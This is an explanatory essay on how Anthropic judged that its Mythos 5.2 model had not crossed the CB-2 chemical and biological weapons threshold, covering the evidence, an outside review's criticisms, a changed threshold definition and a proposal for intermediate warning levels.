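In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge its newest model without any attacks to count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

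Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's safety report, quotes some of the evidence. People worked with the model for up to 16 hours on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report from these tasks had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

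The time saved nearly doubled, but feasibility stayed low. Feasibility is closer to what CB-2 describes, since a team that lacks a rare expert gains little by reaching an unworkable plan sooner, though one that already has the expert might gain a great deal from the time saved. Anthropic had acknowledged in June that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

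Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold but questions whether the same method would give warning of a model that crosses it. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", and asks what result would have changed Anthropic's decision.

A calculation supports this doubt. Suppose a project has five steps, and a team using a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2 per cent chance of completing the fifth. Its chance of finishing the project is 1.3 per cent. Raising the first four steps to 99 per cent increases this only to 1.9 per cent, while raising the fifth to 50 per cent increases it to 33 per cent. Test scores could therefore rise steadily over several models with little change in danger, until an improvement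 in the hardest step increased the danger greatly. That improvement might even come from a technique that a user finds months after the tests.

Small tests are more likely to miss such a technique. If one expert team in ten could find it, a test with eight teams would miss it 43 per cent of the time. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that it may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model had about $50 worth of computing while the people it was compared with had up to three hours, which may have understated the model's ability. The reviewers also found no sign that outsiders had checked the evidence on chemical and biological risks before release.

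The definition of CB-2 has changed as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the definition used to focus on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have met the old definition without meeting the new one, so outsiders should be careful about comparing decisions made before and after the change.

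*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies set warning levels in advance, below the main threshold. With a single threshold, a company can cite any missing ability as a reason to say that a model has not crossed it. Warning levels would require the company to respond to partial progress or justify doing nothing. For instance, Anthropic could have promised an outside review if the estimated time saved passed 12 working days or any report scored 5 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the review on time saved, although its reports scored below 5 for feasibility.

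Warning levels would not catch a jump that skips them, or a technique discovered after release. To catch these, the company would have to repeat the expert tests on models already in use, with the best tools and methods then available. It could also ask new teams to focus on the steps where earlier teams failed, because an improvement there would change the risk most.
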